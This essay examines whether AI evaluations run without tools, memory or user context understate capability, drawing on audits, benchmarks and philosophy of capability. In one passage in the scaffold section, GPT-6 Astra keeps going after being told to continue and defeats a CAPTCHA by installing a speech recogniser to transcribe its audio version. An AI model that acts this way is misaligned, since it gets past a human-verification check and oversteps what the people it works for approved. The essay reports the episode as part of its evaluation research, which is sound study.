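# Do AI evaluations understate capability by testing systems without memory, tools or context?

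## How AI systems are tested and what the tests leave out

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage. It processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model picks the next token based on the ones so far, adds it to the passage, and repeats until the answer is complete. Its context window is the most text it can take into account at one time. A conversation from last week doesn't affect today's answer unless other software copies part of it back into the window.

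Most people only use a model inside a scaffold (some researchers say harness), the software that lets it act in steps, call tools such as a web browser or a command line, and see the results. Many products also keep a store of notes about the user. The model is the trained network alone, and an AI system is the model together with its scaffold, tools, memory and settings. The two can perform very differently on the same task, and readers can easily mistake a test of one for a test of the other.

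Evaluators test AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each answer. The simplest benchmark is a list of questions, such as MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. An evaluator sends the model one question, records the letter it picks, and moves on to the next. The model is stateless, meaning that it starts each task afresh, whereas a stateful system would carry information over from earlier tasks. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) call this offline evaluation in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, and write that researchers nearly always run benchmarks this way.

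An agentic test gives the system a task to carry out instead of a question to answer. The evaluator sets up an environment, such as a computer with a faulty program on it, and the system works step by step until it finishes or reaches a set limit. The score depends on the changes it has made to the program by then.

Either kind of test can be run in isolation, in one fresh session with no memory of earlier work, no user the system knows and often no tools. Critics argue that such tests understate what AI systems can do. Whether they are right may depend on which omission they mean.

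### One fault, five conditions

Suppose an online shop's software sometimes charges customers sales tax twice, but only when they change the delivery address at checkout. Nobody at the shop knows why. A developer asks an AI system to fix the bug.

In the first condition, the system receives one prompt and gives one reply. The prompt contains the complaint and whatever code the developer chose to include, perhaps the file that computes tax. The model can reason about that file and propose a change, but it cannot open the code for the checkout page, which may contain the second tax calculation, or run the program to see whether the change works.

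With tools, the model works in a loop, though its network is the same as in the first condition. The scaffold sends it the complaint and a list of the commands it may use. The model writes a command, such as a search for every place that calls the tax function. The scaffold runs the search and adds the output to the context window, and the model reads it and writes the next command. After a few rounds, the model has found two callers, edited one and run the shop's automated tests. If a test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the window too, and the model can try again.

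The third condition keeps the tools and raises the token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. Every file the model opens and every line of reasoning it writes counts against this budget. With a small budget, the model may have to stop at the first plausible edit. A larger one lets it reproduce the double charge on a test order, look for another cause if its first guess is wrong, and check that the repair has not broken refunds.

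Next, the system gets notes from earlier sessions. A month ago it worked on the shop's discount codes and recorded that the tax tests fail unless one first sets a country code, and that a change of address makes the program recalculate the whole basket. With those notes in its context window, the system may go almost straight to the fault. But if the shop has since rewritten its checkout, notes on the old version can waste time or lead the system to the wrong file. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes such failures, including an old summary that overrides fresh evidence because the system retrieves it more readily.

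In the last condition, the system works beside a developer who knows the code. The developer mentions that a contractor rewrote the address form in the spring, and recognises that one proposed fix would disrupt the monthly export to the accountants. The two have worked together for months, so the developer knows how to word a request and the system has a record of how the developer likes changes laid out. Relational context is what a system gains from a continuing exchange with one user, including both the information and the manner of the exchange. A success here is harder to attribute to the system than a success in the other conditions, because the developer supplied some of the skill.

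### Which conditions evaluators supply

Evaluators now routinely test the strongest models with tools and in a loop. The leading scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, come from models running inside scaffolds. Agentic tests have also spread beyond programming. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) mentions LifeVal, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026 and which covers errands such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. The complaint that evaluators test models without tools is therefore true of many question-and-answer benchmarks, but of few of the tests that developers now put forward for their best systems. Every agentic test also has a token budget, and someone has to decide how large it is.

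Few of these tests carry anything from one task to the next. Ding and colleagues observe that developers usually build and evaluate agents as episodic systems, which take a task, reason over it, call tools, return a result and then reset. The system that repairs the tax fault on Tuesday has no record of that work when it returns to the same code on Wednesday. The survey does cover some exceptions, a specialised branch of benchmarks with questions about long histories or tasks in which the right action depends on something the system stored earlier. Resetting is useful because it makes each task independent of the order in which the others came, and a second evaluator can repeat the test without first recreating months of history.

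Even fewer tests give the system information about a known user. To measure how much difference this makes, Wang and colleagues recruited 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 users of Google's Gemini, who logged in to their own accounts and pasted in 13 set prompts. The researchers compared the answers with those the same models gave to stateless requests and found that the answers from users' accounts varied more. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of answers to stateless requests and 35% of answers in users' accounts.

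That difference in behaviour may not reflect a difference in ability. A second experiment by Wang and colleagues gives closer evidence about ability. They ran 514 MMLU questions with simulated users, placing either someone's old chat history or a short personal profile before each question. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher in every isolated, stateless run than with any of the simulated users. However, the models were small and are now old, and a stranger's chat history doesn't help with an exam question, so the result does not carry over to a developer who knows the shop's code.

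### Products that remember and keep working

Consumer AI products have steadily moved toward keeping memory between conversations. ChatGPT first gained memory in April 2024, as a list of things the user had asked it to remember, and OpenAI now says that memory saves users from starting each conversation from scratch. Products that act on the user's behalf were slower to adopt it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025 with memory switched off, which the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* page lists as one of the product's safety measures.

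By autumn 2026 that caution had gone. The September 29 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduces Dots as always-on agents that make progress between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do alone, and the dot works on its own cloud computer. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, adds that a dot carries context across ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. On December 2 OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Until then, Forlini reports, individual users had needed a plan costing at least $100.

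Meta's rival agent, Muse, also came out in September. According to Meta (2026), Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, comes back when something changes or needs approval, and acts on details that the user mentioned only once. In one of the company's examples, Muse already has friends' dietary restrictions on record before it sends invitations to a dinner party. Meta's announcement describes features but gives no measurement of what the memory adds.

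An agent of this kind working for the online shop might find the double charges in customers' emails before anyone asked it to look, and it might already have notes on the checkout code. An isolated test leaves out both advantages. But a product can also be more limited than the system that was tested. Forlini reports that OpenAI now routes some of a dot's tasks to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, the company's top model when Dots launched. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys anything, and a second agent has to approve whatever it sends to the internet. A laboratory test that runs the strongest model without such restrictions may therefore show more capability than customers get from the product.

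### The Frontier Lag audit

Many academic papers test old models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how old in *Frontier Lag*. They searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model" or "ChatGPT", and got 112,303 records. They then used a language model to sort the records and extract the details of each study. Of these, 18,574 papers met the criteria for inclusion, chiefly that they tested at least one named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, programming, education or science.

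Gringras and Salahshoor compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 is fixed at 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. Across the 12,668 papers for which they could do this, the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap widens by 4.07 points with each year of publication. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common model in the papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

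The median depends heavily on assumed test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read state when the test took place. For the rest, they assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Assuming a full year instead lowers the median to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. The 746 papers that state a date and tested a model with an index score have a median gap of 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. This estimate doesn't require assumed dates, though these papers may not be typical. It seems secure that the typical paper trails the frontier, but the size of the gap is less certain.

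Gringras and Salahshoor's "publication elicitation gap" is the distance between the systems a paper tested and the systems readers will assume it is about. It is calculated by subtracting one model's index score from another's, so it reflects only the age and strength of the models, not the tools, budget or memory that the researchers supplied. A team that gave the best model of the day a single bare prompt would have a gap of zero, while a team that built an elaborate scaffold around GPT-4o in 2026 would have a large one. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, and "elicitation gap" to mean the difference between a measured score and the score that better elicitation would reach. The 10.45 points that Gringras and Salahshoor report are therefore not an estimate of how much missing tools or memory lower scores.

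The audit checked whether papers disclosed the settings they used. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering, and turning it off can change a score substantially. Of 1,044 papers on such models, 2.2% said in the abstract whether the mode was on. The figure was 21.2% for full texts, though the audit could retrieve only about a quarter of all the papers in full. Just 5.6% of the full texts on models capable of using tools disclosed whether the model had any. An unreported setting may still have been on, but readers cannot tell which of the shop's first three conditions the result belongs to. By the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts nonetheless state their conclusions about AI in general.

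If outdated models were making the literature too pessimistic, papers with negative conclusions should test more outdated models than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered this hypothesis but did not find the expected pattern. The difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.20. They also reran none of the studies on newer models, so the audit does not show how many of the conclusions would change.

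One figure in *Frontier Lag* does look like a measure of what poor settings cost. It starts from a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which Claude Opus 4.6 reached at its highest reasoning setting, and descends through nine downgrades, such as less reasoning, a poorer scaffold and no tools. Each downgrade keeps some fraction of the score before it, and the fractions multiply:

G(total) = G(1) × G(2) × … × G(9) ≈ 0.12

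That leaves a score of 9.9%, about an eighth of the original. Modest losses compound, so nine steps that each keep 90% leave only 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor offer the result as a schematic, not a finding, and there are good reasons to treat it that way.

Multiplication is correct only if each downgrade reduces performance by the same fraction whatever the other settings are. The shop's fault shows why that is unlikely. A model without tools cannot run anything or open files, so a larger budget helps it little, and cutting the budget lowers performance less after the tools are removed than before. Multiplying the two losses would count part of the damage twice. One setting can also compensate for another, as when a good scaffold makes up for a careless prompt, and then losing both lowers performance more than the product suggests.

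Four of the nine steps also change the model. The "reasoning" step (0.90) moves from Claude Opus 4.6 to the older Opus 4. The product-tier step (0.88) moves from Opus 4 to the previous generation's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the "scaffold" step (0.53) moves from there to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The "tools" step (0.69) compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o in the same scaffold, so it doesn't remove any tools. These four fractions multiply to 0.29, which is more than half of the total decline on a proportional scale. The other five are estimates that Gringras and Salahshoor interpolated from the nearest published comparisons. To measure the effect of tools or a scaffold, an evaluator has to hold the model fixed and change one setting at a time. Gringras and Salahshoor note that researchers rarely report results in that form.

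## The argument that isolated tests understate capability

The case against isolated testing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evaluators who test in isolation withhold aids that the system would have in use, such as tools, a larger token budget, notes from earlier sessions or a user it knows.
2. The system performs better with those aids.
3. The capability that people want to know about is that of the system with its aids.
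4. So isolated tests understate capability.

The first premise holds more for some aids than for others, since evaluators supply tools far more often than memory or information about the user. The second premise has to be tested for each aid, because it could be true of one and false of another. In the MMLU experiment by Wang and colleagues, for instance, context about a user lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score.

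The third premise concerns what people mean by capability, so no experiment can settle it. A score is the share of tasks that a particular system completed under particular conditions, and it may be an accurate record of that. It understates capability only when someone uses it to estimate something larger. If they are estimating what the AI system does with its aids, the argument needs only to show that the system performs better with them. If they are estimating what the model itself can do, a higher score with an aid supports the argument only when the aid brought out an ability the model already had, because when the aid supplied the ability, the isolated score did not understate the model's own.

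Some critics call a system tested in isolation "severed", which is their own word and not an established technical term. It assumes the third premise, because one can only sever a thing from something that belongs to it. In research on personal assistants, the same metaphor means that a model has no explicit representation of what it doesn't know about its user. An assistant with years of stored conversations could still be severed in that sense.

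### Scores as lower bounds

The most cautious form of the claim is that a test score sets a lower bound on capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, defend this view in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that when a system completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, but they learn much less from a failure because they have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the system's best performance.

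Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first looked nearly harmless, exploiting only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With Project Naptime, a new scaffold built by a different team, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

Write S(c) for a model's success rate under conditions c, and c₀ for the conditions of the isolated test. Then

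S(c₀) ≤ max S(c)

where the maximum covers every set of conditions under consideration. If "capability" means the best performance under any of them, the inequality is true by definition. That makes the lower-bound claim very secure but not very informative, since the maximum could be one point higher than the isolated score or ninety. It also matters which conditions the maximum covers. For the risk that people misuse a system, Barnett and Thiergart write, evaluators need to consider only what humans can elicit from it. For the risk that a system acts on its own against its developers' wishes, they would also have to consider abilities that no human has managed to elicit.

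The inequality does not guarantee that a particular product will score at least S(c₀). A product has its own conditions, c₁, and S(c₁) can easily be lower than S(c₀) if the product has misleading notes in its memory or sends some tasks to a weaker model.

### Uneven losses

A stronger form of the argument is that isolation lowers some systems' scores more than others', which distorts comparisons and trends. If it lowered every score by the same proportion, the scores would all be too low but would still rank the systems correctly. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that identical test conditions can hold some models back more than others. A fair comparison may therefore need different conditions for each model.

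Isolated tests could understate progress between models. Suppose last year's model repairs 30% of faults like the shop's double tax charge in isolation and 35% with tools, while this year's repairs 35% in isolation and 70% with tools. The score rises by five points in isolation but by 35 with tools. Isolated tests could also exaggerate progress. Barnett and Thiergart tentatively think that future systems may depend less on scaffolds and specialised tools than those of 2024 did. If newer models have learned to do unaided what older ones needed a scaffold for, isolated scores will rise faster than scores with aids.

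Some studies have understated models' ability relative to people's by giving the models less preparation. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen re-examined the study in 2023 and noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When he added a few worked examples to the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

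Equal scores can also hide differences between systems. Rust (2026), in *When Intelligence Left the Test*, imagines two systems that each score 82 out of 100 for reasoning about company policy. When an employee asks about claiming the cost of a dinner, one system asks about the amount, the receipt and prior approval. The other agrees to each further request until it has approved an expensive dinner with no itemised receipt. The example is invented, but the failure is plausible, and isolated questions would miss it. But the example gives no reason to think that the scores are too low, and the second system's score looks too high.

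### Systems that change after release

Other critics think that evaluators who test an isolated system are measuring the wrong thing. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, give the most developed version of this view. They write a system's output as a draw from a probability distribution

p(· | z, x)

where x is the current input and z is the system's internal state. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question has the same distribution of answers for every user on every day, and one round of tests before release covers everybody. In products that keep notes between sessions z does change, and researchers are also working on systems whose weights, the numbers that training sets inside the network, keep changing in use. The system that evaluators tested is then only a starting point, from which each user's copy develops in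 its own direction. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study those paths and to forecast where they lead.

Rust goes further, holding that competence in conversation is a property of the path the dialogue takes, not a quantity inside the system. Some forum authors who stress memory and continuity make a related claim about progress. They argue that once a model is capable enough, starting from nothing in each session limits its work.

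If the isolated system is the wrong thing to test, its score is a poor guide to the deployed system's performance, but not necessarily too low. Pacchiardi and colleagues list several ways in which a system can get worse through use. Its accuracy may fall as its context grows longer, or it may become good in one field at the expense of others. If so, a score from release day isn't even a lower bound on how the same product will perform six months later. Claiming that the score is too low therefore requires evidence about how memory and experience affect performance.

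### Succeeding if it tries

Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". "Tried" is in quotation marks because the account does not require a model to have intentions. More precisely, a model M is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, across a range of tasks, M reliably succeeds at X when its output is best explained as directed at doing X. The background conditions include the prompt, the method of choosing tokens from the model's probabilities, and the scaffold.

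The definition requires reliability because a program that picked every token at random would occasionally produce a correct answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly counts a task as within a model's capability only if the probability of success, under a limit on computation, is high enough to rule out lucky guesses. So even on this definition, a model's capabilities depend on the token budget.

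The phrase "some set of background conditions" helps the critics, because a model needs to succeed reliably under only one set of conditions, and failures under a poor prompt or without a scaffold do not count against it. However, a permissive evaluator could choose conditions that make success trivial. For example, the evaluator could tell a model to reply "57" to everything and then ask for the sum of 23 and 34. The model would give the right answer without adding the two numbers.

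The clause about trying excludes such cases, and Harding and Sharadin offer a practical test of whether a model is trying to do the task. The evaluator makes some changes to the input that matter to the task and some that do not. If a model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model that replies "57" to everything fails the first half of this test. So does a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers, when it is given new questions. Success gives a lower bound on capability only if the model did the task and did not reach the right output some other way, so Barnett and Thiergart overstate the case when they write that success on a task conclusively establishes a capability.

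The analysis has a known weakness. Suppose developers train a model so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt gets it to attempt any. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem and point to a possible fix, which is to require that the attempt also be practically available to the model. A perfect filter that blocks every harmful output is an easier case for them. The model keeps the general ability but lacks it in that deployment.

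The argument about isolated tests involves both kinds of ability. The lower-bound claim is about general ability, which a system has if it can do the task under some set of conditions. The third premise, as most buyers and users would understand it, is about ability in deployment, where the product fixes most of the conditions. An isolated test can therefore understate general ability while overstating ability in deployment.

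Harding and Sharadin's account leaves open whether a tool's contribution, such as a calculator's, belongs to the model. The answer depends on where one has already drawn the boundary between the model and its background. They identify the model with its network and treat everything around it as background, but they describe this boundary as largely conventional. A feature that stays the same in all evaluations may count as part of the model, and a sufficiently complex scaffold may create a new model.

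### Obstacles that hide an ability

Since Noam Chomsky's 1965 work on grammar, cognitive scientists have distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity shows itself on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits the psychologist Chaz Firestone with arguing in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should respect this distinction. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, with no reference to knowledge or minds.

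Test performance doesn't always reflect competence. A student may do well by cheating, or do badly because of panic despite knowing the material. Researchers readily look for tricks behind a language model's good scores, but Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers almost never consider what besides incompetence could explain a bad one. Their term for this mistake is "auxiliary oversight", which means assuming that a model that fails a test of some competence must lack it, when an unrelated obstacle may have caused the failure.

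Sometimes a test understates a skill because it also requires another one. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. They asked a model which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each sentence. The two methods gave different results, and models often did better when judged by the probabilities. Some models that track grammar well lack the further skill of answering questions about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar case, in which a model cannot answer a test about other people's false beliefs in the required format but still shows the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to possible endings.

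A shortage of computation can also hide an ability. A person who cannot do a long sum mentally may manage it with pen and paper. Language models also do much better on many problems when they write out intermediate steps. The clearest example in Millière and Rathkopf's paper is an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing any number of times before it answers, without writing anything. The model had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars". With more repetitions, but no added hints, tools or facts, it changed to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

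The third kind of obstacle is inside the network. Models trained on a form of addition can develop a general method while they still hold answers memorised earlier in training, and those answers interfere with the method until further training removes them.

If any failure could be blamed on a hidden obstacle, no result would ever count against a model. Millière and Rathkopf accept that both successes and failures are only defeasible evidence, and they recommend looking inside the network to find out whether an obstacle caused a failure. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that it may be reasonable to discount a model's errors where a contingent limitation, such as competing circuits, stops it from expressing what it has learned. The burden of proof therefore seems to fall on critics who think an isolated test has hidden an ability. They should name the obstacle, remove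 it, and see whether performance recovers.

### Facts that models store but cannot recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a model may fail a factual question. A model that cannot name the band that played its first concert at the Boardwalk club (Oasis) may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and be unable to retrieve it. An ordinary test marks the answer wrong in either case.

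To separate them, the researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. For some questions, the model saw the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and had to complete the sentence or answer a question. A fact counted as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either version. Other questions came without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions, from the band to the club and from the club to the band. A fact counted as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four. The rest were multiple-choice versions. The researchers tested 13 models, both with and without "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

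The strongest models tested, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% with it. In models designed to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, compared with 5–20% of the facts that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model find what it has already stored. If it mainly helped models work out or guess an answer, the difference between these groups would probably be smaller, since each question needs only one fact and no chain of deduction.

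Gemini 3 Pro's errors on rare facts also came mostly from failing to recall facts it had encoded, although researchers had generally attributed such errors to missing knowledge. The model had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Among the encoded facts, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

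Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests when prompted with a passage of about a hundred words, and it counts as known only if the model passes four tests. But the definitions cannot explain the whole gap. On questions that ran in the same direction as the original text, GPT-5 without thinking still failed on about 17% of the facts it had encoded.

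This is good evidence for a limited form of the critics' argument. Thinking adds no outside information, so when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, a test that forbids thinking understates the model's knowledge. But the model could not recall about a tenth of the facts even with thinking. Those facts are in the network in some sense, but a user who asks about them still gets a wrong answer.

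### Aids that do part of the work

Most of the disputed aids give the model something it did not have. These cases are much harder, as the faulty checkout shows.

Suppose the system repairing the double tax charge has a calculator. If the claim is that it can find faults in software, the arithmetic is incidental, and a multiplication error made without the calculator would be an auxiliary obstacle. If the claim is that it can do arithmetic, the calculator has done the task being tested. Researchers have had a similar dispute about reasoning by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human performance on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE; what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw the models do worse, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that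 the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run a short program. If counting is part of reasoning by analogy, the program supplies a missing part of that ability. Otherwise, it reveals an ability the models already have. We can't tell from the scores alone whether counting is part of such reasoning.

With a searchable manual of tax rules, the model must still recognise that it needs a rule, find the right one and apply it to the shop's code. Those steps are most of what people want from a tax adviser, and few clients would mind if the adviser looked up a rule. But the manual replaces knowledge of the rules, so success would be poor evidence that the model knows tax law. It would also be poor evidence that the model can repair software if the manual described this exact fault and how to fix it.

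At that point the manual has become a store of past answers. Millière and Rathkopf deny that a model that does sums from a giant table of memorised results is competent at addition, because the table is useless for any sum it does not contain. The same objection applies to a table outside the network. If last month's notes include the patch for this fault and the system copies it, that is little evidence that it could repair a new one. Notes can also record methods, such as reproducing a fault on a test order before editing anything, which do carry over to new faults. Pacchiardi and colleagues emphasise memory but make a similar distinction. They treat a remembered item, such as a customer's billing record, as factual knowledge, and tools and permissions as "affordances", and they separate both from capabilities.

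The shop's owner may not care about any of this, since customers are no longer paying tax twice. When a claim is about the whole system, a calculator, manual or set of notes that comes with the product counts fully as part of that system. Help from a person doesn't count in the same way, because the person is not part of the product. If the developer mentions that a second tax calculation is hidden in the address form, and the system then deletes it, the developer has done the hard part of the job, which was finding the calculation.

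In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models receive the key steps of a problem. They call this help "scaffolding", meaning support for a learner rather than the software around a model. A larger model divided each problem into steps and worked out the intermediate answers. In a problem about a woman who sells eggs, the steps are to add up the eggs she uses, subtract them from the total and multiply the remainder by the price. The researchers gave the original problems to six small models of two to eight billion parameters. Whenever a model failed, they tried again with the first step solved, then the first two, and so on until only the last step remained.

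Models generally solved more problems when they received more help. On a benchmark of problems about dates and schedules, one model with seven billion parameters solved 22% of a group of problems when it received the overlaps between people's timetables, and 44% when it also received the number of free slots. An and colleagues state that such gains do not reflect improved capability. In their view, the gains show where the model's own reasoning had failed. When they replaced the supplied values with uninformative text, the accuracy of three models fell from 100% to about 12%. They take this as evidence that the effect is distinct from information leakage. The drop also suggests that the models needed the values themselves, as one would expect if the helper had done part of the work.

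The study still shows something about the models, because they had to do the remaining steps themselves. On 65 scheduling problems that combined the same skills, one model with two billion parameters failed about a quarter even when only the last step was left. An and colleagues do not use the word "competence" entirely consistently. Elsewhere in the paper they follow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, for whom competence includes what a learner can achieve with suitable guidance, and they speak of a model's "scaffolded competence". The two statements are compatible if the second describes how close a model is to solving a problem. A critic of isolated testing who used the assisted score as the model's true score would contradict the first.

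### Revealing an ability or replacing it

These cases suggest that an aid reveals an ability if the model still has to perform all the steps that make up that ability, and replaces it if the aid performs any of them. By this standard, extra thinking reveals an ability because the model does everything itself. A hint about the address form replaces the ability to find the fault, but not the ability to fix it.

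Evaluators can check in two ways whether success comes from the system or the aid. They can change the task but not the aid, much as Harding and Sharadin change the numbers in a sum. If they move the shop's fault to another file and the system still edits the file named in its notes, its earlier success came from the notes. They can also give the same aid to a much weaker model. If the weaker model succeeds just as often, the aid was probably enough by itself.

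The criterion depends on how the ability is described. Someone who wants a high score can describe it so broadly, as "keeping a shop's software working", that every aid becomes incidental, while a sceptic can describe it so narrowly that almost any aid replaces part of it. Writing down the claim before the test limits this freedom, but someone still has to choose the description.

Substituting a weaker model can also mislead. The weaker model may fail because it cannot operate the search tool, even though the tool returns the complete solution when used correctly. The difference in scores would then measure skill with the tool, which the evaluator might mistake for skill at the task.

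It can also be hard to separate one step from the next. Choosing what to search for may be half of solving a problem, and a good search result can make the other half trivial. Some abilities have no unaided version to compare with. A system that manages a project for a year must keep records, and it makes little sense to ask whether a network that starts each session afresh already had the ability without them. The third premise is most convincing for such abilities, because only the system with its memory could have them.

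When an evaluation tests for dangerous capabilities, whether an aid reveals a model's ability or substitutes for it may matter less than who can get the aid. If a model can break into a company's computers only with a manual that anyone can download, the company is no safer because some of the knowledge came from the manual. An evaluator would still want to know what an attacker could do with the manual but without the model, to measure how much danger the model adds.

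## What tools and scaffolding add to test scores

A model with no tools cannot attempt most agentic tasks, so researchers studying these tasks mostly compare one scaffold with another. They found that the same model's score differed between scaffolds by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 30 percentage points.

### How four common scaffolds work

The simplest design is the ReAct loop (short for "reasoning and acting"). The model takes one action, reads the result and chooses the next, as it did with tools in the tax example. This removes failures caused by answering without feedback. But nothing checks an action before the scaffold carries it out, and the run usually ends when the model decides the task is finished, so a model that starts with the wrong file may keep working on it.

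A planner-then-executor scaffold has a model write a plan without tools, then gives the plan to the same model in a fresh prompt to carry out. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested a version in which the planner also restates the required answer format. A written plan can keep a long task on course, but the planner writes it before any files have been opened, so any wrong guess about the tax fault becomes part of the plan.

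Starace's planner-actor-rater design adds a check at the end. The planner writes a short list of steps, the actor works through them with tools and submits an answer, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. The planner then revises the list and the cycle repeats. This can catch an answer in the wrong format, or a repair that the actor never tried on a test order. All three roles are the same model under different instructions, and the rater isn't given the correct answer, so the check will probably miss a misunderstanding they share.

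Triframe comes from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. Its check comes before each action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold then executes only the highest-rated action. Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, the same prompt can produce a sensible command one time and a harmful one the next. If one proposed edit to the shop's code would delete a test, the raters can reject it. But Triframe needs many calls to the model for each action, and choosing among proposals doesn't help if they all rest on the same wrong assumption.

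Small technical details can matter as much as these roles. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared runs in which the same model attempted the same task in different scaffolds. In one task, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, had to move a text box in a picture. Its command left the image editor waiting for input that would never come. The openJiuwen scaffold stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model worked out the cause, found that the editor had already saved the picture, checked it and passed. The Pi scaffold has no default time limit for commands, so the model received no message and the run sat idle until the 40-minute deadline.

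That failure is not evidence that Kimi K3 cannot recover from errors, because in Pi it received no indication of one. Li and colleagues also read ten pairs of runs closely and counted 192 responses to a sign of failure, 180 of which the models started without prompting from the scaffold. So the scaffold often contributes by showing the model that something has gone wrong.

A scaffold can also raise a score in ways that an evaluator might not want to count. Li and colleagues compared three scaffolds running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In all three, the model stopped when it met a CAPTCHA and asked the user to complete it. Two of the runs ended there and scored zero. In the third, the openJiuwen scaffold sent its standard message to continue working. After the second such message, the model installed a speech recogniser, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, passed it and scored full marks.

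### A gap that narrowed on SWE-bench Verified

The belief that scaffolds matter a great deal comes largely from early results on SWE-bench Verified. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 33% of the tasks. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

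Those 29 points reflect more than tools. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the best scaffolds often used more computation on each task, for instance by retrying. They also had prompts written for this benchmark, including separate prompts for locating the fault and writing tests. Other teams had worked hard on SWE-bench Verified specifically. People had put much less effort into Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and Pimpale and colleagues forecast a smaller difference there at the start of 2026, with 55% for simple scaffolds and 66% for the best. The measured elicitation gap therefore depends on how much work people have already put into raising scores on that benchmark.

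The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best. Simple scaffolds did much better than 54%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gives 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The survey's scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 across three scaffolds range from 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that small spread comes from mixing the two models.

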